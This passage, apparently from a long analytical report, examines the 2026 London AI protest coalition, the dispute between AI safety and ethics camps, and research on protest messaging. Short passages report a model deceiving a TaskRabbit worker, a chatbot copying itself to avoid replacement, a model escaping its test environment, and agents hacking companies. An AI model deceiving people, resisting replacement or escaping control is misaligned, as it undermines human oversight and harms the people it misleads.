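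That autumn the quarrel reached British politics. Rishi Sunak's government held an AI Safety Summit, mainly about frontier AI, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On 30 October The Citizens, a non-profit journalism organisation, livestreamed a rival People's Summit for AI Safety. The Citizens' director, Clara Maguire, complained in the group's *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety Summit* that the official event "looks years into the future" while ignoring the damage AI was already doing. The organisers wanted governments to break up monopolies, protect privacy and prevent discrimination, and wanted platforms to stop election disinformation. According to the group's *The People's AI Summit*, they also aimed AI-generated adverts at attendees at Bletchley Park.

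Participants in the People's Summit also had a mix of worries. One speaker, the film producer Gale Anne Hurd, said she had been concerned about advanced AI since 1982, when she and James Cameron first thought of *The Terminator*.

More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners made a similar complaint in an open letter published the same day. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Liberty and the Trades Union Congress among the signatories. They called the summit a closed event, too focused on remote existential risks when people were already losing their jobs to algorithms. But they also wrote that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". They objected to the government's priorities and guest list, but this did not rule out working on both kinds of danger. Their letter also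 had trade union support, which the February 2026 march lacked.

### The objection to an alliance in 2026

Bender and Hanna were no less critical by May 2026, when they spent an hour of their podcast mocking a panel on the existential threat of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted the week before (*Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna, 2026). Their guest Maréchal, who works on technology policy, said progressives were falling for the idea that the enemy of their enemy is their friend. Effective altruists, whose movement funds much of the work on AI safety, were quarrelling with the technology industry's right wing. Maréchal did not think this made them allies of progressives, and suspected that their money was part of the alliance's appeal.

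She also thought that talk of rogue machines plays down human responsibility. When politicians discuss nuclear weapons, nobody imagines that the bombs make the decisions, but she thought extinction campaigners seemed to blame an imaginary being for what AI companies do. This is unfair to PauseAI, which marched to the companies' offices and addressed its demand to their chief executives.

Some of Maréchal's colleagues in Washington hoped to find policies that would reduce both present harms and the risk of extinction. She considered this impossible because, in her view, the risk of extinction is "made up". Even if she is right, the policies could still reduce present harms. An audit that catches a biased hiring program helps the rejected applicants, whatever the audit's supporters believe about superintelligence. She also described a press conference that Sanders held with leaders of unions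 for nurses, teachers, flight attendants and car workers. He alluded to extinction in his opening remarks, but the union leaders impressed her with how well they spoke about work. They evidently managed to make their case beside someone who warns of extinction.

A more practical worry is that fear of catastrophe could produce the wrong laws. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (November 2026) warns that strict licences, limits based on computing power and expensive compliance rules could favour established laboratories over smaller developers. This objection applies more to licensing than to a pause, which would stop the leading laboratories too, although they would keep their lead while it lasted.

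### Three claims that need different evidence

In a 2023 article, Bender and Hanna say that extinction by AI is a fantasy, that talk of it promotes AI companies' products, and that such talk draws attention away from people AI already harms. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

Showing that extinction is a fantasy requires good reasons to think either that AI will never be able to kill everyone or that it would not do so if it could. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a rogue superintelligence would run into physical limits and that researchers would have several chances to intervene. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a machine would resist being switched off merely because it had a goal to finish. She points out in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that a person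 sent to fetch coffee doesn't start by accumulating all the world's resources.

The same essay checks two famous stories against the transcripts. In one, GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha by pretending to have poor eyesight. Researchers had told it to hire someone and given it an account and a false name. In the other, a chatbot copied itself to a new server to avoid being replaced, after researchers told it to achieve its goal "at all cost". These tests are weak evidence that models want to survive.

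Models' behavior without such instructions would be better evidence. By September 2026 AI agents had hacked real companies, which is hard to dismiss as fiction, though it falls far short of killing everyone. A machine can also be dangerous without a will to live. Mitchell herself told Quanta Magazine that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it was only playing a role.

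Some critics have also underestimated how fast AI is improving. David Krueger, one of Sanders's guests, said the leading companies were using AI to write almost all of their code. Hanna called this "bullshit", but by the end of 2026 AI was writing most of their code. Such progress makes it harder to justify Bender's confidence that nobody will ever build superintelligence.

The claim about advertising needs evidence about companies and their customers. Quanta's essay notes that OpenAI published the TaskRabbit story without mentioning how much the researchers had helped, and suggests that such stories are "the best advertising money can't buy". Internal documents showing deliberate exaggeration would support the claim, as would sales that rose after a frightening announcement for no other apparent reason. It isn't enough that investment and talk of extinction grew at the same time. *Examining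 Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rush to build more AI then made people worry.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, complained in January that talk of doom was unhelpful to the industry, according to Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI*. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and would lose money if they slowed down. Huang also suspected some people in the industry of asking for rules that would "suffocate startups". His comments support the ethics camp's suspicion that large companies use fear to shape regulation, but not the idea that fear sells AI.

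Even if a company profits from a warning, the danger may be real. A car maker might boast that its new model is almost too fast to handle, and accident figures could show that it is. PauseAI has no AI to sell and wants the companies to stop building stronger models. sayyesdono's complaint still applies, however, because campaigners can promote a product without meaning to. One way to check would be to ask people who had just heard a speech about extinction whether it had raised their opinion of the chatbots already on sale.

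The claim about attention is certainly true of speaking time, since a minute spent on extinction can't also go to data centres. It is harder to establish in politics, because nobody can see what newspapers, donors and lawmakers would have done otherwise. Hanna's example is SB 1047, the California safety bill that Soares thought too mild. She said it had foreclosed laws on discrimination, workers' rights and transparency about data, but she named no bill that failed because of it. California passed a law on transparency about training data in the same session.

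At the People's Summit, Cori Crider of the legal campaign group Foxglove told Sunak to stop "rabbiting on about killer robots" and get the Digital Markets Bill through Parliament intact, because it would give regulators power over technology monopolies. The government's AI summit may have taken up ministers' time, but it did not stop the bill, which Parliament passed the following May.

The declaration governments signed at Bletchley Park also covered more than catastrophes, and The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* concluded that worries about the summit's narrow focus had been "somewhat misplaced". Warnings about extinction might even help efforts to address present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* argues that they strengthen the case for regulating AI now by showing how much is at stake. Researchers have also tested in experiments whether such warnings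 make people care less about present harms.

### What the two camps share

Safety and ethics campaigners oppose many of the same companies. Crider's attack on monopolies would have fitted easily with Kent's speech in February. But Maréchal thought a common opponent was a poor basis for friendship, so a lasting alliance needs common aims as well.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* used an AI model to sort more than 3,500 papers on AI ethics and AI safety by how they treat the other field, and researchers checked 272 of them by hand. About 95 per cent barely engaged with the other field. Only 32 papers, most of them from ethics, set out to reject the other side's thinking, and 59 seriously tried to connect the two. Open hostility is therefore rare in academic papers, although the count leaves out social media, where it may be more common.

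The same study suggests problems that the fields could work on together, such as what safety tests can prove and how safeguards interfere with one another. For example, methods that make a model less abusive have also biased it against marginalised groups. Safety papers call for auditors independent of the companies, which ethics papers trying to connect the fields rarely discuss. Papers from both fields largely agree that competition makes developers less careful, and disagree mainly about whether anyone could enforce a promise to cooperate. sayyesdono would probably recognise that account of how the system shapes the companies.

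It also describes "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share a venue and keep their own agendas, much as they did at the February march. Such groups can present a united front to regulators, but may neglect problems that need both kinds of expertise.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* recommends joint research programmes and places to meet. It finds that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two fields. It also mentions a complaint from the safety side that calls for "justice" can be too vague for an engineer to act on. The paper treats broad support for the 2023 pause letter as common ground, but this overstates the agreement, since Gebru and Bender criticised the letter.

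Researchers who share a problem may still not want to march together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* deliberately leaves out the two communities' political and moral beliefs, which are much of what Maréchal objects to. Some organisations are less opposed. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch takes long-term dangers seriously but objects to giving superintelligence outsized attention while existing models urgently need regulation. A group with that view could join a mixed march if the organisers gave present harms enough speaking time.

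Even sayyesdono saw potential in the crowd's different strands coming together, which is close to what Lurken wanted. The marchers clearly wanted to resist, and sayyesdono doubted that the people at the front spoke for all of them. But sayyesdono wrote that this particular alliance "may not be the front to back".

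## What research shows about mixed messages and mixed crowds

Researchers have tested two ideas that bear on the march, though nobody tested them on the London marchers. Bender and Hanna argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. If they are right, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about those harms. The march's organisers hoped that a broad crowd would be more persuasive than a narrow one, in which case people who see a broad crowd on the news should come away more sympathetic.

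### Whether fear of extinction displaces other fears

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with their opening lines: one group read about AI as a catastrophe, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items from real news stories in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

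Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how much people who read about extinction differed from those who read nothing. A dash means the researchers did not use that measure that month.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
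| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, enough that a few effects would appear by chance, so they corrected for this. After the correction, the only firm results are that the headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm and, in February, of immediate harm too.

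There is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The one result that supports the critics came in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the same readers rated those harms as more likely, if anything, and the drop did not reappear in June, when more people took part.

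The experiments are weaker evidence about politics, because survey respondents can rate every danger highly, whereas a minister with one slot in the legislative timetable has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as a person, similarly says that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction argument but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was also careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

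People in the experiments also read only five items and answered straight away, so the results don't show how three years of such headlines would affect them. The later experiments repeated parts of the earlier ones, which makes a fluke less likely, but the same two researchers ran all of them.

philh had the opposite worry, that speeches about monopolies and data centres would drown out extinction. Hoes and Gilardi did have a group that read only about immediate harms, but their analysis concentrates on the effect of the extinction stories, because that was what critics had complained about. Whether a speech about jobs makes a listener less worried about extinction is just as important for a joint march, and much less studied.

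### Which dangers make people act

People can worry about a danger without joining a protest against it. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people to find which dangers would mobilise them. Messages about jobs and children worked best, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

They suggest three reasons. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their lives. They also point out that hardly anyone searched online for "AI regulation" after the 2023 pause letter or the Bletchley Park summit, but that searches rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, a danger any parent can imagine for their child.

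The result is more credible because it contradicts the researchers' own experience. They say early warnings of extinction moved them to act, but conclude that people like them are unusual. They also mention an exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected both public opinion and policy. They explain that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities. If so, people are put off by having nothing familiar to compare the danger with, rather than by its size. The news in September 2026 of AI agents hacking real companies, almost a year after the message test, may have made the danger a little more familiar.

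A British trial had similar results. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the essay by the technology founder who compared the march with a Pennsylvania petition, summarises the trial, which Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, ran in March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. For willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

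The top score is exactly 100, so the other scores seem to be relative to it, and 14 probably doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people would act. The ranking is more useful, and it fits how often data centres and water came up on the London march.

PauseAI's partners brought the issues most likely to get people onto the street, but those issues have the least to do with a pause. A person who signs a petition because data centres use too much water has shown only that they will act on AI. The recruitment argument depends on such people later coming to worry about extinction, and none of these studies followed participants for long enough to see whether they did.

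Autonomous weapons looked like a better issue for uniting the camps. Transformer had seen research by Social Change Lab which found that they were the issue most likely to make the public view AI as a threat, and suggested that they could help build a broader movement. Transformer did not say how many people took part or how large the effect was. The finding may come from the same project as the March trial. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on the grants website Manifund, Social Change Lab listed AI warfare among the harms it planned to compare, and said that virtually no research existed on how to mobilise people around AI governance.

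Weapons could be the issue that frightens people most while water is the one that mobilises them most, because people's attitudes often don't match their actions. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), who all work with Social Change Lab, show this on a different subject in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*. They gave 3,493 British adults either one of five arguments for protecting the right to protest or an unrelated text, and used more than 30 versions of each argument so that the result would not depend on particular wording. All five arguments made attitudes more favourable, but only the argument that protest works, illustrated with campaigns that had won, changed what people did. It raised by 2 percentage points the share who clicked through to a petition or a tool for contacting their MP, yet it had the smallest effect on attitudes.

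Opinion polls are also less clear about weapons than Transformer's report suggests. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 54 per cent of American adults were very concerned about weapons that choose and fire on targets by themselves, but similar shares were very concerned about misinformation (56 per cent) and government surveillance (53 per cent). The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) found that 71 per cent of the British public were concerned about autonomous weapons, but 72 per cent were concerned about driverless cars and similar robots, and driverless cars have not produced a mass movement.

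Opposition to AI weapons may also be fragile. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent were in favour, but opinions changed when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was working on them. PauseAI faces the same objection, that other countries will carry on, whenever it calls for a pause. Tavera's argument that rival states can cooperate addressed that objection, though nobody has tested whether it changes minds.

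### Varied people and varied demands

Message tests show one text to one reader, whereas a passer-by on York Way saw a whole crowd. Tilly's idea was that politicians respond to a crowd's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Two political scientists in Belgium, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave, tested this in an experiment published in 2017. They showed Belgian politicians television news items about a demonstration, altered so that the demonstrators seemed more or less worthy, united, numerous and committed. These differences affected how important the politicians thought the issue was, which side they took and what they intended to do. Numbers and unity had the largest effects.

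Wouters later ran similar experiments with ordinary Belgians and added diversity to Tilly's list. A more diverse crowd tended to win more support, presumably because more viewers could see someone like themselves in it.

In this research, diversity is about who the demonstrators are and unity is about whether they agree on what they want, so a crowd can have both. If an illustrator, a nurse and a software engineer all carry placards saying "Pause AI", a viewer sees three kinds of people with one demand, which should be persuasive on both counts. If their placards are instead about copyright, chatbots and extinction, the crowd is just as diverse but no longer looks united.

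The February march was closer to the second picture. The marchers were varied, but they carried two groups' placards and asked for both a pause and citizens' assemblies. Fournes tried to repair this in his speech by focusing on the one thing they agreed on. A news viewer who saw his speech but not the placards would have seen something like the ideal protest.

This suggests that Miller's precaution of separate branding had a drawback, because it showed strangers that the organisers wanted different things. The Belgian experiments suggest it would be better to recruit as widely as possible and give everyone the same placard, as the American campaigners behind "Freeze AI Now" tried to do in October. To do that, the London groups would have had to agree on a demand, which they had not done.

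The Belgian study is an imperfect guide to the London march. Its researchers controlled what the politicians saw, while coverage of the march depended on what each reporter chose to describe. The politicians also gave their reactions immediately after watching, before any industry lobbyist could try to influence them. Crowd size mattered too, and a crowd of 300 is small even if its members agree.

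The case for a mixed message is stronger when the audience is mixed too. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, based on a survey of 2,911 British adults and five focus groups, found at least six ways of thinking about AI, each with its own hopes and limits, whereas the usual debate assumes two camps. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* found that many people are for and against AI at once. Such people may have no trouble with a march about both jobs and extinction. Most of the public has never joined the quarrel between safety and ethics campaigners.

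A speaker can also join the dangers into a single story, which would let a crowd be varied without appearing to disagree. The American research firm Engagious tested one such story in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). It begins with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moves on to an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment and hacked others, and then to catastrophes that people might cause with AI or that AI might cause by itself. It ends with a list of laws, including compulsory safety tests, a way to switch AI off in a crisis and more say for citizens over data centres. Almost all of these topics came up at King's Cross, but their order depended on the order of the speakers, and nobody explained how one led to the next. The list does not include a pause, so even if the message succeeded, that would be only partly good news for PauseAI.

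Researchers' advice about tone is conflicting. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends telling fewer stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm, and explaining more about how people can design AI to serve the public. The London marchers told many stories of both kinds. But in the trial by Ostarek and colleagues, texts about companies using the courts to shut down protest did the most to turn people against the current restrictions, mainly by making them angry. The two pieces of advice have different aims, since people who want to understand how AI might be made fairer need different information from people deciding whether to sign a petition.

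Almost three-quarters of the British public think protest rarely or never makes a difference, and the researchers recommend telling them about ordinary people who won. Kent may have strayed from the subject of AI, but she told the crowd about her court victory over Apple. Of the February speeches that people described afterwards, hers came closest to the only kind of message that got participants in the trial to do anything.

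### Earlier coalitions

The campaign against genetically modified food in Europe is the most hopeful precedent for a mixed alliance. In the late 1990s, environmental groups, consumer groups, religious groups and farmers all opposed the new crops, for reasons ranging from concern for the soil to religious belief. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 33 to 51 per cent of the public in Britain and from 46 to 65 per cent in France. Iceland, a British supermarket chain, gave up genetically modified ingredients in March 1998, and most of its large European competitors had followed by spring 1999. That June, five governments refused to approve any more of the crops, which in effect stopped new approvals across the European Union for several years.

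The campaigners did this without enormous demonstrations. Small groups got into the newspapers by dressing as superheroes to occupy the offices of the seed company Monsanto, or by protesting naked at a food summit. So a march of 300 people is not too small to matter.

Luck also played a part. Mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep had nothing to do with genetic modification, but both were in the news just as the modified crops arrived, and they made people suspicious of what scientists and farmers were doing. The hacking incidents of 2026 are more closely related to what PauseAI warns about, and may help its campaign in a similar way.

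In other ways the London coalition had a harder task. A farmer and a bishop who disliked modified maize for different reasons could both be satisfied when a supermarket stopped selling it, but no single act like that would have satisfied all the marchers. Shoppers also lost almost nothing when modified food disappeared, because it was not much cheaper or better, whereas by 2026 more than a billion people used AI. And a single country could keep a crop out of its fields, but could not stop a company in California from training a model. The campaign against modified crops is good evidence that people with different motives can win together when one concrete act satisfies all of them, but much weaker evidence about a coalition whose members need different things.

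The Women's March of January 2017 resembles the London march more in its crowd than in its demands. Dana Fisher, an American sociologist, and her colleagues surveyed people at the march in Washington and found that they had come for many different reasons, often several at once. Burns-Curd, the London marcher who worried about paperclips, is similarly hard to place in a single category. The survey makes it less surprising that the London marchers mixed their worries, and suggests that organisers need not assume each cause has a separate group of supporters.

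However, Fisher's team asked marchers why they had come but did not ask spectators what they had understood, which was philh's concern. The Washington march also had an obvious opponent in Donald Trump, who had become president the day before, and it drew hundreds of thousands of people. A march that large gets news coverage whatever its message, but organisers of a march of 300 people depend much more on having a clear one.

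The climate movement has the most experience of connecting a present harm to a distant one. According to Transformer, it made a global problem tangible by tying it to things like traffic pollution. That worked partly because cars emit both the fumes that make children cough and the carbon dioxide that warms the planet, so taking cars off the road reduces both. Very few of the London marchers' complaints share a remedy with a distant harm in this way, although a worldwide limit on data centres would come close to being one.

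### Measuring the march itself

Nobody seems to have measured whether the February march changed anyone's mind, and an ordinary poll could not have done it. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* used three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each to see how the public reacted to climate activists. With samples of that size, opinion has to shift by about 3 percentage points between two surveys before anyone can be confident that the change is real. In Britain that is more than one and a half million adults, so each marcher would have had to persuade over 5,000 people.

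Opinion was also moving for other reasons. Jack Stilgoe, who co-wrote the King's College survey, said in June that people were becoming more concerned about AI. Sources disagree about whether worry over loss of control has changed. Trippenbach and colleagues write that about 60 per cent of people are worried about it and that the figure has held steady. The founder's essay cites a fall from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, which it attributes to the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works. The polls probably asked different questions. Nobody could separate the march's effect on opinion from these other changes.

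An experiment could do better, because it can guarantee that people notice the march. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a trial in which people read press articles about British climate protests and then gave their opinions. Reading one article had weak effects, and the researchers did not know whether the effects of many articles would add up or fade. Research on an Extinction Rebellion protest found that the effect depended on which news source people saw.

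The same method would suit the London march. Researchers could show some people Evans's column, others Transformer's report and others a report on PauseAI's own protest in June 2025, then ask all of them what the protesters wanted and whether they agreed. To separate the effect of mixed demands from the effect of a mixed crowd, the researchers would also need versions of the same report in which the same crowd carried a single slogan.

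Effects on policy are harder to test. A minister who read about the march might also have had a briefing from ControlAI that month, seen the news about Anthropic and the Pentagon, and had a letter from a constituent about a data centre. Researchers can interview politicians or show them invented news reports, as Wouters and Walgrave did, but they can't observe what would have happened in 2026 without the march. The organisers could at least have asked the people in the church hall for permission to send them questions a year later. The answers would have shown how many of those who came about jobs or art had begun to worry about extinction, and how many had stopped coming.

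## Whether the alliance lasted through 2026

The organisers' actions after February are easier to follow than the marchers' opinions. PauseAI and Pull the Plug both kept campaigning and marched through London again that year, but on different days, PauseAI on 21 November and Pull the Plug on 5 December. By then PauseAI had gained tens of thousands of supporters from a single burst of news, and campaigners in San Francisco had built a broad coalition of their own.

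### PauseAI's plans in the spring

That spring, PauseAI UK reviewed its previous year's work and called the King's Cross march "a great success of coalition building" between two historically opposed camps. In the same review, it restated its own purpose more narrowly, saying it would concentrate on AI that matches or exceeds human ability rather than on current harms.

PauseAI UK believed that the worst dangers come from future systems, and it expected a group that warns about them to grow faster than one that campaigns on present harms. It assumed that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before worrying about superhuman AI. As models improved, more people would get that evidence and look for a group to join, and PauseAI's name is easy to find. PauseAI UK therefore considered the AI companies its most effective marketing tool. On this theory, Pull the Plug could add people to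 a march, but most of PauseAI's long-term growth would come from progress in AI.

In line with the theory, PauseAI UK planned to hold a bigger conference in London and use it to recruit for a protest at least twice the size of February's. It did not mention a second march with Pull the Plug. It was still building coalitions, but it was now gathering organisations to support a specific law, its AI liability bill. It was also drafting amendments to a cyber security bill, one of which the MP Iqbal Mohamed tabled. Another proposal would have created a way to report cyberattacks that use AI in new ways to the government's AI Security Institute. PauseAI Global could fund all this work only until the end of June, and PauseAI UK had no money beyond that.

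### Whether the protests were doubling

PauseAI UK also wrote that attendance at its protests had doubled about every seven months. A sympathetic reader checked the figures and objected that the latest figure, 300, included everyone Pull the Plug had brought. The reader thought that if half the crowd was PauseAI's, the sequence was more like 20, 20, 40 and 150, which does not look much like steady doubling.

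The objection changes the growth rate. Growth from about 20 people in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026 is nearly four doublings in 27 months, or one every seven months. Growth from 20 to 150 over the same period is nearly three doublings, or one every nine months. On these figures, PauseAI gets its seven-month rate only by counting its partner's marchers as its own growth.

Miller accepted that 300 might overstate the trend, but said that sign-ups, which were only for PauseAI, showed a similar one. They rose from a little over 100 for the June 2025 protest to 227 for the February 2026 march. That is better evidence, though two events can't establish a trend. He also explained that a protest in February 2025 had been unusually small because he was busy and had put less work into it. Attendance therefore depends on the organisers' time as well as on public concern, and a group that hires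 a deputy director can expect bigger protests even if public opinion stays the same.

Turnout in November provides a rough test of whether attendance kept doubling every seven months. At that rate, a march of 300 in February would have grown to a little over 700 by 21 November, and a march of 150 to about 360. A turnout of 1,000 would exceed both forecasts. But most of the new interest came within a few days in September, whereas a doubling time describes smooth growth.

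### San Francisco

American campaigners worked in the opposite order, starting with a fairly narrow event and adding partners later. Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco on 21 March with speakers who included Nate Soares, David Krueger and Berkeley professor Will Fithian. For its next march, on 11 July, it brought in 13 groups and looked for speakers among them.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has many readers in AI safety, told them to expect the participants to be "half from our conspiracy and half from random anti-data-center-type groups". "Conspiracy" was his joking term for people who worry about superintelligence. He thought such a march basically had to work this way. His proportions were an impression, not a count, but they resemble the even split that PauseAI UK claimed for London.

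Unlike the London groups, the organisers presented a single message. They asked the head of every major laboratory to commit publicly to pausing if all the others credibly did the same. They deliberately worded this to go slightly further than a pause in principle. Sloan quotes a post in which the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company, wrote that "we expect that we would slow down" if other leading developers verifiably did so too. The organisers argued that this expectation was not a commitment.

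An organiser said about 200 people were expected, and Sloan estimated a crowd in the low hundreds, with a marching band. So the San Francisco coalition was about the size of London's and apparently just as mixed. Yet Sloan, who came because the demand was so clear, went home pleased. That is one person's opinion, and someone who came about data centres might have felt ignored. But it suggests that a mixed crowd need not obscure a demand for a pause if the organisers make it the only demand.

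Another supporter urged employees of the AI companies to join the July march even if they disliked some of the chants, warning that "if you stay home to avoid the noise, the noise is all that's left". If everyone who objects to a broad march avoids the next one, it will become less like the march they wanted. The same argument applies to philh, who was put off by the speeches in London.

The coalition was still active in the autumn. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters during October's national protest, and that the protesters wanted Congress to pass more thoughtful regulation as well as a freeze. These two demands are easier to reconcile than a pause and a binding citizens' assembly.

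### The warning in September

In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI was advancing so fast that it could soon wipe out humanity. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). There had already been many news reports of AI agents hacking real companies.

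PauseAI called an emergency protest outside Downing Street. Laiba Rehman, one of the organisers, was an astrophysics student who had paused her degree because she thought AI might cause human extinction within two years. "I do cry about it a few times a week," she says in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. Foot dates the protest to Tuesday 15 September and IBTimes UK dates it to the Wednesday, so there may have been two protests, or one of the reports may be wrong.

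Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Miller said the message had suddenly clicked.

PauseAI UK's spring theory had predicted this. Events in AI frightened people, who then looked for a group already warning about the danger. They did not need Pull the Plug to introduce them to the subject through jobs or art.

The surge is compatible with the message tests, in which extinction did worst at getting people to act. The tests measured the average response, which matters more to someone trying to win over a majority. A message that moves very few people can still transform a group that had about 100 reliable volunteers, provided enough people hear it. Britain has roughly 55 million adults, so even 50,000 new supporters would be fewer than one in a thousand.

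The messenger was also different. Participants in the tests read a text prepared by researchers, while the public in September heard from Coxon, who had just quit his job at one of the companies. Foot reports that some sceptics still suspected a marketing ploy, though that is harder to believe of someone who had left than of a company's announcement about its own product.

The September news was about present harm as well as extinction, since it included AI agents breaking into company systems. Miller went from discussing those break-ins to talking about agents taking down power plants or compromising banks. Pull the Plug had warned in February about AI going rogue inside essential infrastructure. Both camps could cite the hacking, so the surge isn't evidence of how an extinction warning would have done without it.

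The earlier alliance may also have helped by making PauseAI's name more familiar by September. The February march had brought the group coverage in MIT Technology Review, the Independent and the Wall Street Journal, but it is not known how many of the new supporters had heard of it that way.

Signing up is also much easier than marching. The surge gave PauseAI a long list of people to contact, but only a small share of them marched in November. Even if "tens of thousands" meant only 20,000, the 1,000 people reported at the march would equal just 5 per cent of that number, and some of them had been members for years. Many supporters presumably lived too far from London to attend.

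Louise Haigh, the deputy to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Trades Union Congress in Brighton that ministers needed to "heed the warnings" of people developing the technology. Foot dates the speech to the day of the protest. Haigh spoke of huge risks to national security and society without the right guard-rails. Her audience was trade unionists, who have good reason to ask about jobs, so she was raising the fear of catastrophe in a setting where the ethics camp would normally expect to lead.

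### Two marches in a fortnight

The autumn marches took almost the same route, from the BBC's Broadcasting House to Downing Street. In February the marchers had walked between company offices, and PauseAI had addressed its demand to chief executives. By November both groups were taking their demands to the government, as Pull the Plug had wanted from the start.

| | 21 November | 5 December |
|---|---|---|
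| Organisers | PauseAI | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion |
| Main demand | A halt to advanced AI until it is safe and under democratic control | Democratic oversight and regulation of AI, with controls on data centres |
| Placards | Stupid ways to die, the AI safety gap, time to regulate | "Stop AI before it stops us" |
| Turnout | Hundreds (Anadolu Ajansı) or about 1,000 (Mills) | Hundreds (Mills) |

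The two figures for November may be close, since a reporter who saw 900 people could fairly write either. Anadolu Ajansı is an established news agency, but "hundreds" could mean anything from 200 to 999. Mills, who writes for a small AI news site, also reports that PauseAI described the march as its largest yet, so the higher figure may have come from the organisers. PauseAI alone probably drew more people in November than the whole coalition had in February.

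The December turnout is even less certain. Mills gives only "hundreds", while Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, a report for the Telugu edition of the Indian news site Gulte, calls the protest huge. If Mills is right, Pull the Plug and its new partner also drew hundreds of people without PauseAI, though it is unknown whether the crowd was bigger than February's.

In November, PauseAI still had some things in common with its former partners. One placard had almost the same wording as a February chant that it was not too late to regulate. PauseAI's speakers asked the government for stricter rules, and Mills reports that the proposed halt would last until there were "democratic controls" and safety checks that outsiders could verify. The phrase "democratic controls" may be Mills's own. If it was PauseAI's, the group had moved closer to Pull the Plug since February, when PauseAI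 wanted a pause until people knew how to build powerful AI safely.

Pull the Plug kept the old title, March Against The Machines, but widened its alliance in a different direction, letting people who signed up choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. Someone afraid of extinction would have had to tick "Other". The trade union bloc was an attempt to fill the most obvious gap in the February coalition, but Mills names no unions among the marchers. He does mention the activist Daze Aghaji and Duncan McCann, the head of technology at the Good Law Project, which campaigns through the courts.

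Green Christian, a religious environmental group, also supported the December march. It worried about the "psycho-spiritual" effects of AI and recommended Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on the subject. But it took its central demand, that governments and technology companies should not make the decisions alone, almost word for word from Pull the Plug. In February, the two main partners had each written their own invitation with their own demand, whereas the December partners shared a demand despite their more varied concerns.

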